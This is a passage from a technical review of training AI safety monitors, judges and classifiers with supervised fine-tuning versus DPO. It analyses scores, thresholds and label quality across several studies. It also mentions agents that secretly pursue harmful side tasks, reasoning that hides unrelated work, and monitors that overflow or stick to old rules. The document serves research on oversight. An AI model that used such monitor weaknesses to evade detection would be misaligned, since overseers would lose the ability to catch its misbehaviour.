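The pattern extends beyond these two cases. For three cues (the validation code, the forced wrong start and the examples with the answer always in the same position), the scores imply that few answers moved, so a higher score means fewer flags. Each monitor has 12 scores on these cues. The DPO monitor flagged fewer transcripts than the untrained model in ten of the 12, while the monitor trained with supervised fine-tuning flagged more in all 12. For most of the other cues, a middling share of answers moved, so a lower score could come from either more flags or fewer.

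DPO's two exceptions are both on moral scenarios. With the forced wrong start, its score falls from 93.92 to 84.62, which implies that it flagged noticeably more than the untrained model. The change with the validation code is small. If DPO had only raised the threshold for every transcript, flags would have fallen everywhere, so it must have changed something else too. We can't tell from the scores whether that change was an improvement.

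### Why the two methods moved in opposite directions

The fine-tuned monitor plausibly has a higher flag rate because it imitates its teachers. Outside the unauthorised-access cue, both teachers score below the untrained model in all 28 cases, and supervised fine-tuning lowered the student's score in all 28. On unauthorised access, the teachers mostly score higher than the untrained model, and fine-tuning raised the student's score. The student's scores therefore moved towards its teachers' scores even though the filter had removed the teachers' incorrect verdicts.

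As a teacher, GPT-5-nano flagged transcripts more readily than its earlier results suggested. In the first comparison of monitors, it rarely raised false alarms. With the MoME prompt, it flagged at least 45% of the transcripts in the validation-code case, where very few answers had changed. The new prompt may explain this, because it instructs the monitor to flag anything that could plausibly reduce safety.

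The training labels may also have lowered the scores from supervised fine-tuning. They seem to require the monitor to flag honest mistakes, but under the MES it should pass a wrong answer that the cue didn't change. If Qwen3-4B answers a chemistry question incorrectly both with and without the cue, a monitor that flags the transcript follows its training but loses points on the test. This would be most common on difficult questions, and supervised fine-tuning did lose most on the graduate-level science questions, where its average fell by 9.4 points, compared with 4.3 to 5.2 points on the other sources. However, AIME is also difficult, and the fall there was about the same as on the moral scenarios.

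DPO may have lowered the flag rate because "no misbehaviour" was the correct verdict in most pairs, or because GPT-5-nano wrote most of the chosen reports. Publishing the breakdown of verdicts and report authors in the pairs would be enough to check both explanations.

### What else the comparison leaves open

Even with a better score, the experiment wouldn't isolate the effect of pairs. Yang and colleagues don't report the value of β in the DPO loss, and that value affects how much training on the same pairs changes the monitor.

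They also don't say which model DPO started from. The name of the DPO monitor suggests it started from the untrained Qwen model, but they describe the filtered reports as "establishing a foundation" before the monitor tackles edge cases, which suggests supervised fine-tuning came first. If so, they compared supervised fine-tuning alone with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, and DPO had to undo the rise in the flag rate before it could bring the rate below its original level.

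The training data also differ in size and content. The 7,352 pairs contain 14,704 reports, nearly two and a half times as many as the 6,000 filtered reports, and the two sets may come from different transcripts. A fairer test would fine-tune one copy of the model on the chosen reports from the pairs and train the other on the complete pairs. The training would then differ only in the rejected reports and the loss that uses them.

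Yang and colleagues report the scores without error bars and mention no repeated training runs. The test itself also adds noise, because the monitors' outputs are sampled at a temperature of 0.7. A monitor that gives "true" a probability of 60% can therefore give different verdicts on the same transcript. Averaging several attempts per transcript would reduce this noise, and training several copies with different random seeds would show how much the scores vary between training runs.

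Some of the scores probably come from very few transcripts. Each year of AIME has 30 problems, so a random fifth would leave about six transcripts per cue, and one verdict would change the flag rate by 17 percentage points. Ties would be natural with so few transcripts. On the AIME 2024 questions with a mark beside an option, the untrained and DPO monitors both score 89.79, and the fine-tuned monitor and GPT-5-nano both score 79.31. These small sources are also where DPO leads on six cues.

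The random split probably also put many questions in both the training and the test data. If all eight transcripts of a question went into the split, the chance that the other seven all landed in the test data with a given test transcript is 0.2⁷, or about one in 78,000, so the monitor would nearly always have trained on another transcript of the same question. Splitting by question prevents this. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), which trains the monitored models instead of the monitor, fixes its split for supervised fine-tuning before the teacher model writes any training text.

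*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark paper with the same first author, corrects some of these problems but doesn't repeat the comparison. It matches 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with 1,505 benign responses to the same tasks. For cued questions, it keeps only cases in which the model answered correctly without the cue and switched to the cued answer with it. It also divides misses by the number of examples of misbehaviour and false alarms by the number of benign responses.

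Yang, Hu and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on 153,581 new samples, but with supervised fine-tuning. They kept the training solutions separate from the test. Their work therefore provides a better way to measure monitors, but it does not settle whether DPO improved the MoME monitor. The MoME paper includes neither code nor verdicts for individual transcripts, so other researchers cannot recalculate its scores with the new measures.

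### Separating better discrimination from a moved threshold

Even reporting the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately would be a large improvement. If training lowered one without raising the other, the monitor would have improved on those transcripts, but if one fell and the other rose, training might only have moved the threshold.

Researchers who want a single number often use g-mean², which comes from Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*. In its simplest form, given by *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), it is the product in the last column of the table of invented monitors. A monitor that always flags or never flags scores 0. For experiments with cues, the usual version is

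$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR}\times\sqrt{\text{TNR}_{0}\times\text{TNR}_{1}}$$

TPR is the share of misbehaviour that the monitor flags. TNR₀ is the share of transcripts without a cue that it passes, and TNR₁ is the share it passes when a cue was present but the model didn't give the cued answer. Separating TNR₀ from TNR₁ prevents a monitor from scoring well on easy transcripts without a cue while flagging every transcript where the model didn't follow the cue.

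The measure also corrects for answers that match the cue by chance. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares how often the model gives the cued answer with and without the cue. If the rates are 40% and 15%, the cue accounts for at least 25 of every 40 cued answers, or 62.5%, although nobody can tell which ones. A useful monitor should flag at least that share of the cued answers. The paper calculates its uncertainty by resampling whole questions, which would also suit MoME, where eight transcripts share each question.

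Small samples can make g-mean² unreliable. In one condition of *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), only 15 cued transcripts counted as innocent, and the monitor flagged all of them. The score would have been 0, but the 95% confidence interval for the share correctly passed ran up to 20.4%. Using the corresponding rate from another condition would have given a score of 0.82. The paper therefore omits this score, and the same precaution would make sense for the AIME results.

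G-mean² still changes with the threshold. For monitor A, the invented monitor with three thresholds, the simple g-mean² is 0.49 at the high threshold, 0.70 at the middle one and 0.57 at the low one, although its discrimination is the same at all three. A rise from 0.49 to 0.70 after training could therefore come entirely from a better threshold.

To measure discrimination, a researcher needs a suspicion score for each transcript instead of a yes or no. The MoME monitor can provide one without further training because its report begins with the verdict. The researcher can take the probabilities of "true" and "false" at that position and use their ratio as the score. This gives a full ROC curve for each of the untrained, fine-tuned and DPO monitors. The three curves will coincide if training only moved the threshold, but if DPO improved discrimination, its curve will lie above the untrained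 monitor's, at least at false-alarm rates a laboratory could accept.

The researcher can use the same scores to compare the monitors at equal flag rates. Suppose 20 of 100 transcripts are bad, the untrained monitor flags 18 of them along with 22 good ones, and the DPO monitor flags 14 bad ones and 6 good ones. The researcher raises the untrained monitor's threshold until it also flags 20 transcripts. If it still catches 14 bad ones, DPO achieved no more than a new threshold would have. If it catches only 11, training on the pairs made the DPO monitor better at separating good transcripts from bad ones. The researcher should choose the threshold on separate transcripts and use it for every cue, since a laboratory wouldn't know in advance which cue a model had seen.

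## Evidence from trained judges and safety classifiers

Judges compare or rate answers, and safety classifiers look for harmful prompts and answers. Both do work similar to monitoring, since they read a text and return a verdict, often with reasons. Several developers have trained them on judgement pairs, and the results help show whether DPO's advantage over SFT in the MoME experiment recurs when one model writes both judgements in a pair and the score depends on whether the verdicts are correct.

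### Right and wrong judgements from one model

*Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge called Con-J from Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Each training case is a question with two answers. One human annotator chose the better answer and another checked the choice. The training data included about 120,000 cases of creative writing, 50,000 of mathematics and 50,000 of code. Con-J writes its rationale before the number of the better answer, so its verdict, unlike a MoME monitor's, can draw on its reasons.

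Ye, Li and colleagues used the untrained model to write both judgements in every pair. They sampled eight judgements of each case and paired correct ones with incorrect ones. This produced no pairs when all eight agreed, so they also told the model which answer was better, once correctly and once incorrectly, and asked for a judgement to match. That gave them a pair even for cases where the samples were unanimous. They left the hint out of the prompt used for training.

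Con-J's pairs avoid both shortcuts that MoME's pairs may contain. A judgement's author is no clue to whether it is correct, and Ye, Li and colleagues shuffled the two answers, so neither position is usually the right one. The pairs still contain a smaller clue, because judgements without a readable verdict count as incorrect, including those cut off at 512 tokens. Training on the pairs therefore also teaches the judge to finish within that limit.

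The table gives the share of correct verdicts, in percent.

| Version of the judge | Creative writing | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| SFT on correct judgements | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| DPO alone | 72.2 | 81.3 | 70.3 |
| DPO with a supervised term (Con-J) | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |
| Con-J without hinted pairs | 61.3 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| Con-J without rationales | 72.6 | 84.1 | 71.0 |

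On average, SFT raised accuracy by 1.2 points and DPO alone raised it by 15.0. A moved threshold can't explain this gain. For a judge, the nearest equivalent would be a stronger preference for the first answer, which wouldn't raise accuracy when the better answer is equally likely to come first or second. Con-J is therefore much better evidence than MoME that training on pairs can improve discrimination.

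The size of the gap is less certain, because training may have barely changed the SFT version. Con-J's learning rate was 0.0000005, a twentieth of the rate in both MoME runs, and the paper gives no separate rate for the SFT version. Ye, Li and colleagues also trained a conventional reward model, which outputs a score instead of text, on the same human choices. Its learning rate was 18 times Con-J's, and it reached 69.4%, 84.8% and 69.4%. The human choices therefore contained enough information for a large improvement, but the SFT version learned almost none of it. Training on filtered judgements has also worked much better elsewhere, as in *Self-Taught Evaluators*.

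A model that trains on its own writing also has less to learn from SFT. Averaged over everything the model might write, the gradient of its own log-probability is zero:

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) = 0$$

The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to one. If the filter kept every judgement, the training updates would cancel out on average, and training would at first change nothing. The judge therefore learns only because the filter removes some judgements. It learns almost nothing from a case that it always judges correctly, and a case that it always judges incorrectly leaves no example to train on. It learns mostly from cases that it judges correctly only some of the time. Hinted judgements are an exception, because the model wrote them under a different prompt.

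Removing the hinted pairs from Con-J lowered accuracy by 11.1 points in creative writing, 7.6 in mathematics and 1.9 in code. Some of this loss may come from having fewer pairs, but the hints also cover cases that the model confidently gets wrong. To use hints for a monitor, a developer could ask one model for two reports on each transcript, telling it the first time that there is misbehaviour and the second time that there is none. That could produce a pair for nearly every transcript, not only for those on which two monitors disagree. If the labels are wrong, however, this method would mark fluent arguments for the wrong verdict as chosen.

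Ye, Li and colleagues gave the supervised term a weight of only one millionth because they found that a larger weight raised the likelihood of the fixed-format judgements too quickly. If β was 0.1, the DPO gradient started with a weight of 0.05, which is 50,000 times as large. Yet accuracy in mathematics was 3.7 points higher with the supervised term. Ye, Li and colleagues suggest that the term prevented likelihood displacement, because without it the chosen judgements in mathematics became much less likely than under the reference model. A term this weak could hardly have prevented that, so the difference may reflect chance variation between training runs. Variation of that size would be too small to explain the large gap between DPO and SFT in writing and mathematics.

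### What pairs do to the reasons

Ye, Li and colleagues sorted the judgements by verdict alone, but training on them also improved the rationales. Six graduate students rated rationales for 100 mathematics cases. The average score for correctness rose from 2.95 to 3.47 out of 5, while the score for consistency with the verdict fell from 2.91 to 2.87 out of 3. This suggests that judgement pairs can improve a model's written explanations as well as its verdicts, so reports are not the only way to teach the writing.

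The inconsistent rationales were mostly vague. Some praised a clear calculation without naming the answer that contained it, and others listed faults in both answers. When GPT-4o gave a rationale a low consistency score, the judge's verdict was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 85.0% overall. Human reviewers could treat such vagueness in a monitor's report as a sign that its verdict may be wrong.

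Better rationales may also make better training data. Ye, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the chosen judgements in a sample of mathematics pairs. They then trained one judge on 3,181 pairs whose rationale got full marks and another on 3,181 whose rationale did not. The first judge was right 67.6% of the time and the second 64.3%. The difference might come from the rationales, but questions on which the model can write a perfect rationale may also be clearer and have more reliable labels.

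Leaving out rationales made no significant difference to accuracy on the ordinary tests, but it did matter when the training data contained a misleading pattern. In one experiment, Ye, Li and colleagues added a redundant restatement to every preferred answer in the mathematics training data, then tested the versions with and without rationales on unaltered answers. When the better answer was longer, the version without rationales was right 83.0% of the time and the version with them 68.0%. When the better answer was not longer, the figures were 47.1% and 58.7%. Both versions had learned to favour length, but writing a rationale reduced the effect. A monitor could similarly learn to rely on a harmless feature that happens to accompany misbehaviour in its training transcripts.

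### Three kinds of pairs in SFR-Judge

*Direct Judgement Preference Optimization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes SFR-Judge, a family of judges trained on about 680,000 pairs. The judges can choose between two answers, rate one answer, or decide whether an answer meets a requirement. The last task is the closest to monitoring because it requires a yes-or-no judgement on a single text.

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote 20 judgements of each case, and the existing human or model annotations determined which were correct. The training data combines three kinds of pairs:

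- Critique pairs, 70% of the total, contain a correct and an incorrect judgement, each with its critique before the verdict.
- Verdict pairs, 15%, contain the same judgements without the critique.
- Deduction pairs, 15%, reverse the task. Given a correct judgement, the model has to reconstruct the answer that it evaluates. The original answer is the chosen text, and a reconstruction by the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the rejected one.

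The same model wrote both texts in each critique pair and each verdict pair. Authorship can help identify the rejected text only in the deduction pairs, where one particular model wrote every rejected text.

Wang, Xu and colleagues trained the judges in a single stage on the sum of the DPO and SFT losses. They compared several versions of the eight-billion-parameter judge, all starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first two columns of results give accuracy in percent, and the last gives the correlation with reference ratings.

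| Training | Choosing between two answers | Yes-or-no verdicts | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 82.4 | 0.55 |
| SFT only | 73.2 | 82.8 | 0.66 |
| SFT and DPO, no verdict pairs | 76.3 | 84.3 | 0.68 |
| SFT and DPO, no deduction pairs | 80.3 | 84.8 | 0.70 |
| SFT and DPO, all pairs | 80.9 | 85.4 | 0.68 |

SFT alone improved the choice between answers by 1.9 points and yes-or-no verdicts by 0.4. Adding DPO improved them by another 7.7 and 2.6 points. The pattern is the same as in Con-J, but the effect is smaller and every trained version used SFT. The experiment therefore shows that adding judgement pairs to SFT helps, but not whether the pairs can replace it.

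For ratings, by contrast, SFT raised the correlation by 0.11 and DPO added only 0.02. This is probably because good ratings depend partly on using the scale as the annotators do, which a model can learn by imitation. A monitor's report also has fields that use a scale, such as severity and confidence. Training on filtered reports may therefore teach those fields better, even if pairs are better for the verdict. None of the studies considered here tested this on monitors.

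Removing the verdict pairs lowers accuracy in choosing between answers from 80.9% to 76.3%, a loss of more than half of DPO's gain, although these pairs make up only 15% of the data and the trained judge still writes a critique before it decides. Wang, Xu and colleagues added them to keep a long critique from diluting the verdict, and the result suggests that this works. A developer with a set of MoME-style pairs could easily add a second copy of each pair that keeps only the verdicts.

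The deduction pairs matter much less. Removing them lowered both accuracy figures by 0.6 points and raised the correlation on ratings by 0.02. These differences are small and the comparison includes no repeated training runs, so the deduction pairs may have no effect.

The scores for choosing between answers are also slightly inflated. On most of the tests, Wang, Xu and colleagues ran each judge twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and reported the better run, which favours judges that are sensitive to order. This is unlikely to explain a gain of 7.7 points, but it could affect the smaller differences.

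Another experiment shows how much the results of DPO depend on the starting model. Wang, Xu and colleagues trained two models with DPO on the same 12,500 pairs about answers based on supplied documents. The model that started from the finished eight-billion-parameter SFR-Judge reached 55.6% accuracy on a test of such answers, while the one that started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 45.2%. Both results came with β at 0.01, the lowest value they tried. Training on pairs from a narrow domain therefore did not make up for a lack of broad earlier training in judgement.

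### DPO after SFT in a safety classifier

Developers of safety classifiers often run SFT first and DPO second. This order tests what judgement pairs add to a model already trained on reports, which differs from what MoME tests.

In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers from Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters. Each classifier reads a user's prompt and a model's response, reasons step by step, and then decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. The researchers took labels from four existing datasets and had GPT-4o write reasoning to justify them, which produced 127,544 examples with about 460,000 reasoning steps. They did not filter the examples for correct verdicts, since GPT-4o had been given the correct labels.

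After SFT, Liu and colleagues had each classifier judge the training examples several times. They kept the examples that it judged correctly only some of the time, and for each one paired a correct output with an incorrect output. These examples lie near the classifier's own decision boundary. MoME takes its pairs from examples on which two other models disagree, and these may be far from the decision boundary of the model being trained.

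To find more examples, Liu and colleagues trained three further classifiers on different subsets of the data and added their mixed cases. This gave 23,000 pairs for the smallest classifier, 14,000 for the middle one and 15,000 for the largest. They also multiplied the loss for each pair by a weight between 0.8 and 1.2, which was higher when the classifier was wrong more often.

The table gives F1 averaged over the three tasks.

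| Training | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, one dataset | 74.32 | 73.61 | 78.89 |
| SFT on reasoned examples | 81.01 | 81.94 | 83.34 |
| SFT, then DPO on the classifier's own pairs | 81.53 | 82.15 | 83.59 |
| SFT, then DPO on all pairs | 81.98 | 82.61 | 84.04 |

Models trained with SFT on reasoned examples scored 4.5 to 8.3 points higher than models trained only on labels from the largest of the four datasets. Liu and colleagues also trained label-only models on all four datasets, but these are a poor baseline. The largest of these models scored 56.57 on refusals, compared with 87.65 when trained on one dataset, so the combined data seems to have had a problem unrelated to the lack of reasoning.

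The DPO stage then added 0.7 to 1.0 points. Seven of the nine individual task scores rose and two fell. The smallest classifier lost 1.4 points on harmful prompts and gained 3.0 on refusals. Some of the gain might come from a change in the classification threshold, which affects F1.

Even this small gain may not come from the pairs, because Liu and colleagues also kept a supervised term with a weight of 2 during the DPO stage. They set β to 0.01, so at the start of the stage, when every margin is 0, DPO pushes up the probability of the chosen output with a weight of 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005. Outputs average about 260 tokens, so the supervised term has a weight of 2/260, or about 0.008, if it is averaged over tokens. If it is summed over tokens, as in the paper's formula for SFT, the weight is 2. In both cases, the supervised term initially pushes up the probability of the chosen output more than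 DPO does. Continuing SFT on the same correct outputs, without the incorrect ones, would show whether the pairs contributed anything.

After SFT, the largest classifier was still 16.7 points short of a perfect score, so DPO had room to improve it, but the DPO stage closed only about 4% of that gap. By comparison, Con-J eliminated 59% of the untrained judge's errors in mathematics.

Some of the remaining gap was probably due to faulty test labels. Liu and colleagues asked three annotators to relabel a sample of the classifier's apparent errors. With the corrected labels, the largest classifier's score on harmful prompts rose from 81.09 to 89.92, more than ten times the average gain from DPO. The correction was biased in the classifier's favour, because the annotators saw its verdicts and explanations and reviewed only cases where it disagreed with the label. GPT-4o, using step-by-step reasoning,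 gained only 3.3 points on the same tests. Even so, a difference of less than one point means little on a test with this many doubtful labels.

Selecting hard cases also picks up mislabelled training examples. A good classifier usually disagrees with a wrong label, but if it agrees even once, the example is treated as a hard case and its pair gets extra weight.

### Disputed reasoning traces

ReasoningShield (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a monitor because it reads a model's chain of thought. It looks for harmful content in the reasoning, such as instructions for a crime, even when the final answer leaves that content out. It does not try to detect cheating or concealed goals.

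Three open models (Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and Gemma-3-27B) analysed reasoning from four other models step by step, ending each analysis with a rating of safe, potentially harmful or harmful. Li and colleagues used the roughly 4,000 examples on which all three agreed for SFT and the roughly 3,000 disputed examples for DPO. The majority rating became the final label for a disputed example, and human experts decided the label when all three ratings differed. In each DPO pair, the chosen analysis matched the final label and the rejected one did not.

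This is a sensible use of disagreement, but it raises the authorship problem again. When Li and colleagues tested the three models as classifiers with their own prompt, Qwen's F1 on reasoning from open models was 89.0 and Gemma's was 73.7. If Gemma also disagreed with the majority most often in the training data, it wrote a disproportionate share of the rejected analyses. Training could then lower ReasoningShield's DPO loss by teaching it to avoid Gemma's style.

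The finished ReasoningShield classifier, which has three billion parameters, scored 91.8 on reasoning from four open models that had also supplied training data. It scored 81.4 on reasoning from four commercial models that had not. GPT-4o, given the same prompt, scored 87.8 on the open models and 80.2 on the commercial ones. ReasoningShield scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen, one of its teacher models and 24 times its size, on the open models and 1.1 points lower on the commercial ones. Human reviewers checked ReasoningShield's analyses of 120 risky transcripts and found that 89.2% identified evidence supporting the correct rating.

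These results show that SFT and DPO together can produce a good small classifier of reasoning. They cover only the finished system, so we can't tell from them how much DPO contributed. Comparing the classifier before and after DPO wouldn't isolate DPO's effect either, because the second stage adds 3,000 harder examples as well as a new loss. A fair test would compare the finished classifier with one trained by SFT alone on all 7,000 examples, using the chosen analyses for the disputed ones.

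### When the labels are unreliable

Con-J and SFR-Judge were trained on mostly good labels. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) studied training with less reliable labels in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*. Their models solved school mathematics problems, wrote database queries and followed instructions, so none of them was a judge or a monitor. The experiment is still relevant because it separates errors in the SFT data from errors in the pairs.

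A small model supervised a larger one. The small model wrote the answers for SFT, many of them wrong, and a classifier built on the same small model chose the better answer in each pair of the larger model's answers for DPO. After SFT, the larger model was more accurate than the small model in all four settings, though it also learned some of the small model's mistakes. DPO then improved the larger model little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse.

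Unreliable comparisons were the main cause. On the mathematics problems, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt replaced the classifier with a perfect one that had access to the correct answers. DPO then improved the model, even when the SFT data contained mistakes. With perfect comparisons, a low β worked best because it let the model change a lot. With unreliable comparisons, only a narrow range of β values helped at all, because a lower β let the model learn the classifier's errors and a higher β kept it too close to the flawed SFT model.

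Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to correct the SFT data:

1. Split the SFT data in half and train a model on each half.
2. Have each model answer the questions in the half it has not seen.
3. Ask the supervisor to compare each new answer with the existing one.
4. Replace the existing answer where the supervisor prefers the new one, starting with its most confident choices and changing at most 15% of the data.
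5. Train a new model from the original pretrained model on the corrected data, and repeat.

Refinement outperformed DPO in all four settings. Each round starts again from the pretrained model, so mistakes from an earlier round persist only if they are still in the data. When Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt replaced answers without asking the supervisor, performance fell, so even unreliable comparisons helped.

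The pattern was similar with people. Workers spent one to two minutes writing an answer to each of 1,000 instructions, and 30 to 60 seconds on each comparison of answers. Over two rounds, performance improved faster and more steadily with refinement than with DPO, where it either rose slowly or levelled off, depending on β.

Removing doubtful pairs helped DPO too. After one round on the mathematics problems, accuracy was 32% with all of the classifier's comparisons and 36% with only the most confident 15%. A developer who has to train a monitor on imperfect labels could start by removing the least confident ones, provided that confidence indicates which labels are right.

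Refinement might not correct errors in MoME's labels, because MoME's rules seem to require a flag for every honest mistake. If the SFT data contained a report that flags one, refinement would have a second monitor, trained on other transcripts, write an alternative report that calls the answer an honest error. A person who compared the two could replace the bad report. But if MoME's rules decided the comparison, the flag would win again with complete confidence. Neither refinement nor a confidence filter would then correct the error, so refinement needs a reviewer whose mistakes differ from those already in the data.

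### Comparing the studies

The gains in the final table come from different tests and are on different scales, so a larger gain in one row than in another doesn't show that the method is better. Within a row, the gains show how much of the benefit comes from SFT and how much from DPO. Con-J is the only system here whose developers tried DPO without SFT, and its SFT version may have had an unsuitable learning rate. SFR-Judge is the most useful comparison for a developer who already plans to use SFT and only has to decide whether to add the DPO loss. GuardReasoner's much smaller gain is a reason not to expect as much from a DPO stage in which a supervised term contributes much of the training signal.

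| Study | Starting point | Source of pairs | Gain from SFT | Further gain from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye, Li and colleagues: Con-J | Untrained judge, 7 billion parameters | The same model's judgements, some written with a hint | 1.2 points of accuracy | DPO instead of SFT: 13.8 points more than SFT |
| Wang, Xu and colleagues: SFR-Judge | Untrained judge, 8 billion parameters | A larger model's judgements, plus reconstructed answers | 1.9 points choosing between answers, 0.4 on yes-or-no verdicts | 7.7 and 2.6 points, with both losses in one stage |
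| Liu and colleagues: GuardReasoner | Llama models, 1 to 8 billion parameters | Mixed verdicts by the SFT model and three others like it | 4.5 to 8.3 points of F1 over training on labels alone | 0.7 to 1.0 points, with a strong supervised term |
| Li and colleagues: ReasoningShield | Llama models, 1 and 3 billion parameters | Disagreements among three larger models | Not separated in the main results | Not separated in the main results |
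| Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt: label refinement | Pretrained models, 7 and 70 billion parameters | The model's own answers, compared by a smaller model | More accurate than the supervisor in all four settings | Little or none; correcting the SFT data helped more |

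## Training on the verdict alone

Filtered reports and judgement pairs train a monitor on hundreds of tokens besides the verdict. A developer can instead train on the verdict alone. Martin and Roger (2026) tested this in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, using supervised fine-tuning on a single token.

### One token as the target

The prompt contains the transcript and the criteria for misbehaviour. It tells the monitor to answer "1" if the transcript meets the criteria and "0" if it doesn't, and training applies the loss only to that answer. The monitor's suspicion score is

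$$s = \frac{P(1)}{P(1)+P(0)}$$

where P(1) and P(0) are the probabilities the monitor gives to the two answers. If it gives "1" a probability of 0.30, "0" a probability of 0.60 and all other tokens 0.10, the score is 0.33.

All of the loss falls on the decision, because there are no brackets, quotations or rationale to learn. Much of the difference between SFT and DPO also disappears. Let ℓ be the log odds of the correct verdict, which is its log-probability minus that of the incorrect one. If the monitor puts all its probability on the two verdicts, the losses are

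$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log\sigma(\ell), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(\ell-\ell_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

where ℓ_ref is the log odds under the reference model. Both losses push the correct verdict up and the incorrect one down, and they are identical if β is 1 and the reference is undecided. A single yes or no therefore already contains the contrast that judgement pairs are meant to provide.

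SFT also has an advantage when the reference model is confidently wrong. Suppose the reference model gives the correct verdict a probability of 1%, and training raises it to 10%. The monitor would still be wrong nine times in ten, but with β at 1, the DPO loss is only 0.09. The SFT loss is 2.30, and this transcript still produces a large gradient under SFT.

### What one-token training improved

Martin and Roger trained Qwen3 models with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters, which can either answer at once or reason first. Their main test used transcripts from ControlArena, a set of environments in which an AI agent completes a coding task and sometimes also does something harmful that nobody requested. They trained on two of the environments and tested on two others. They also trained separate monitors on conversations about cyberattacks, conversations about chemical weapons, and film reviews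 labelled as positive or negative.

Training on the cyber conversations improved the monitor 75% as much as training on agent transcripts did. Adding cyber conversations to the agent transcripts also helped, and the monitor was still improving when there were 14 cyber conversations for each agent transcript. A laboratory with few examples of agent misbehaviour could therefore supplement them with related data. The gains remained when Martin and Roger paraphrased the prompt or asked for "yes" and "no" instead of "1" and "0", so the improvement did not depend on one format.

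Another test used samples of reasoning about biology questions, some of which hid work on an unrelated maths problem. The monitor trained on film reviews did surprisingly well. Martin and Roger attribute this partly to the untrained model's poor calibration on these texts. But shifting every score by the same amount would leave the area under the curve (AUC) unchanged, so training on film reviews must have changed the order of the scores. Some of the benefit of one-token training may come from learning to express a judgement in one token, whatever the subject.

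One-token training on the cyber conversations also improved the 8-billion-parameter model in a format that the training did not include. When the model reasoned before giving a score from 0 to 100, its AUC rose from 0.84 to 0.94. On agent transcripts, Martin and Roger found that the untrained model detected a harmful side task in only some attempts, while the trained model mentioned it in nearly all of eight attempts. The trained model also gave a higher suspicion score when it detected one. Its scores for innocent transcripts rose slightly but stayed well below 50.

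Training also changed the summaries the models wrote. Models trained on agent transcripts both mentioned the harmful action and called it suspicious more often. Models trained on cyber conversations mentioned it no more often than before, but were more likely to call it suspicious when they did. The cyber data seems to have changed how the models judged the action, but not whether they noticed it. The published test covers only transcripts that contain a harmful action, so it doesn't rule out that summaries of innocent transcripts became more accusatory too.

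Martin and Roger then replaced the labels with the model's own verdicts. They had the model reason about each training transcript before giving a verdict, trained it to give that verdict in one token, and repeated the process five times. Performance improved with every round and approached that of a model trained on the true labels. This works because the model judges better when it reasons, so training on its reasoned verdicts can improve its immediate ones. The method does not guard against mistakes that the model makes consistently when it reasons.

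Nearly all of these results come from one family of models. In a preliminary test on gpt-oss-20b, a model built to reason before every answer, the gains with reasoning were small and inconsistent. The training data was also unusually clean. The cyber conversations were generated from prompts for clear-cut cases, and a stronger model then checked the conversations. The results may not hold with labels as faulty as MoME's.

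This training may also fail to transfer to new kinds of misbehaviour. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) used one-token training to teach Gemma-3 models to detect lies. The models' AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, barely better than with a prompt alone.

### When the monitor ignores its prompt

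One-token training on a single task can also make a monitor worse at following its instructions. Martin and Roger found two such failures. The first, which they call overflowing, is applying a broader rule than the one in the prompt. After training on the cyber conversations, the monitor also flagged chemical weapons and misinformation, although the prompt covered only cyberattacks. The second, sticking, is applying the old rule after the prompt changes. When asked whether the user was French, the monitor still answered "yes" to cyberattacks, although the untrained model had answered this question correctly.

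The training data explains both failures. Every example had the same prompt, so the monitor could ignore it without increasing its loss. The data also contained no harmful requests outside cybersecurity, so "flag anything harmful" fitted the labels as well as the intended rule did. Ignoring the prompt could be a serious problem for a laboratory. If the laboratory adds a new kind of misbehaviour to the prompt, the monitor will keep looking for the old kinds, and tests on those will not reveal the failure.

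Martin and Roger largely corrected both failures by then training the monitor on general instructions and responses. This only slightly reduced its performance on the original task.

A developer could also prevent the failures by varying the rules during training. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trained safety classifiers on agent transcripts with lists of 1 to 100 rules. Some examples come in pairs that share a transcript but differ in a permission or an exception, which changes the correct verdict. A classifier that ignores the rules gets one of each pair wrong. But Feng and colleagues didn't test classifiers trained without them, so the benefit of the pairs is unproven.

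### Verdicts mixed with long texts

Mixing verdicts with general instruction data in one training run, to preserve instruction following, can leave the verdicts with very little weight in the loss. Training software usually averages the loss over all the target tokens in a batch, so long responses count for far more than one-token verdicts. Martin and Roger combined 3,000 labelled agent transcripts with 200,000 general instructions whose responses averaged about 4,000 tokens, which put 3,000 verdict tokens among about 800 million others. A shuffled batch of 64 examples would contain about one verdict, which would supply roughly 1/250,000 of the loss terms, compared with 1/64 in a batch of verdicts alone.

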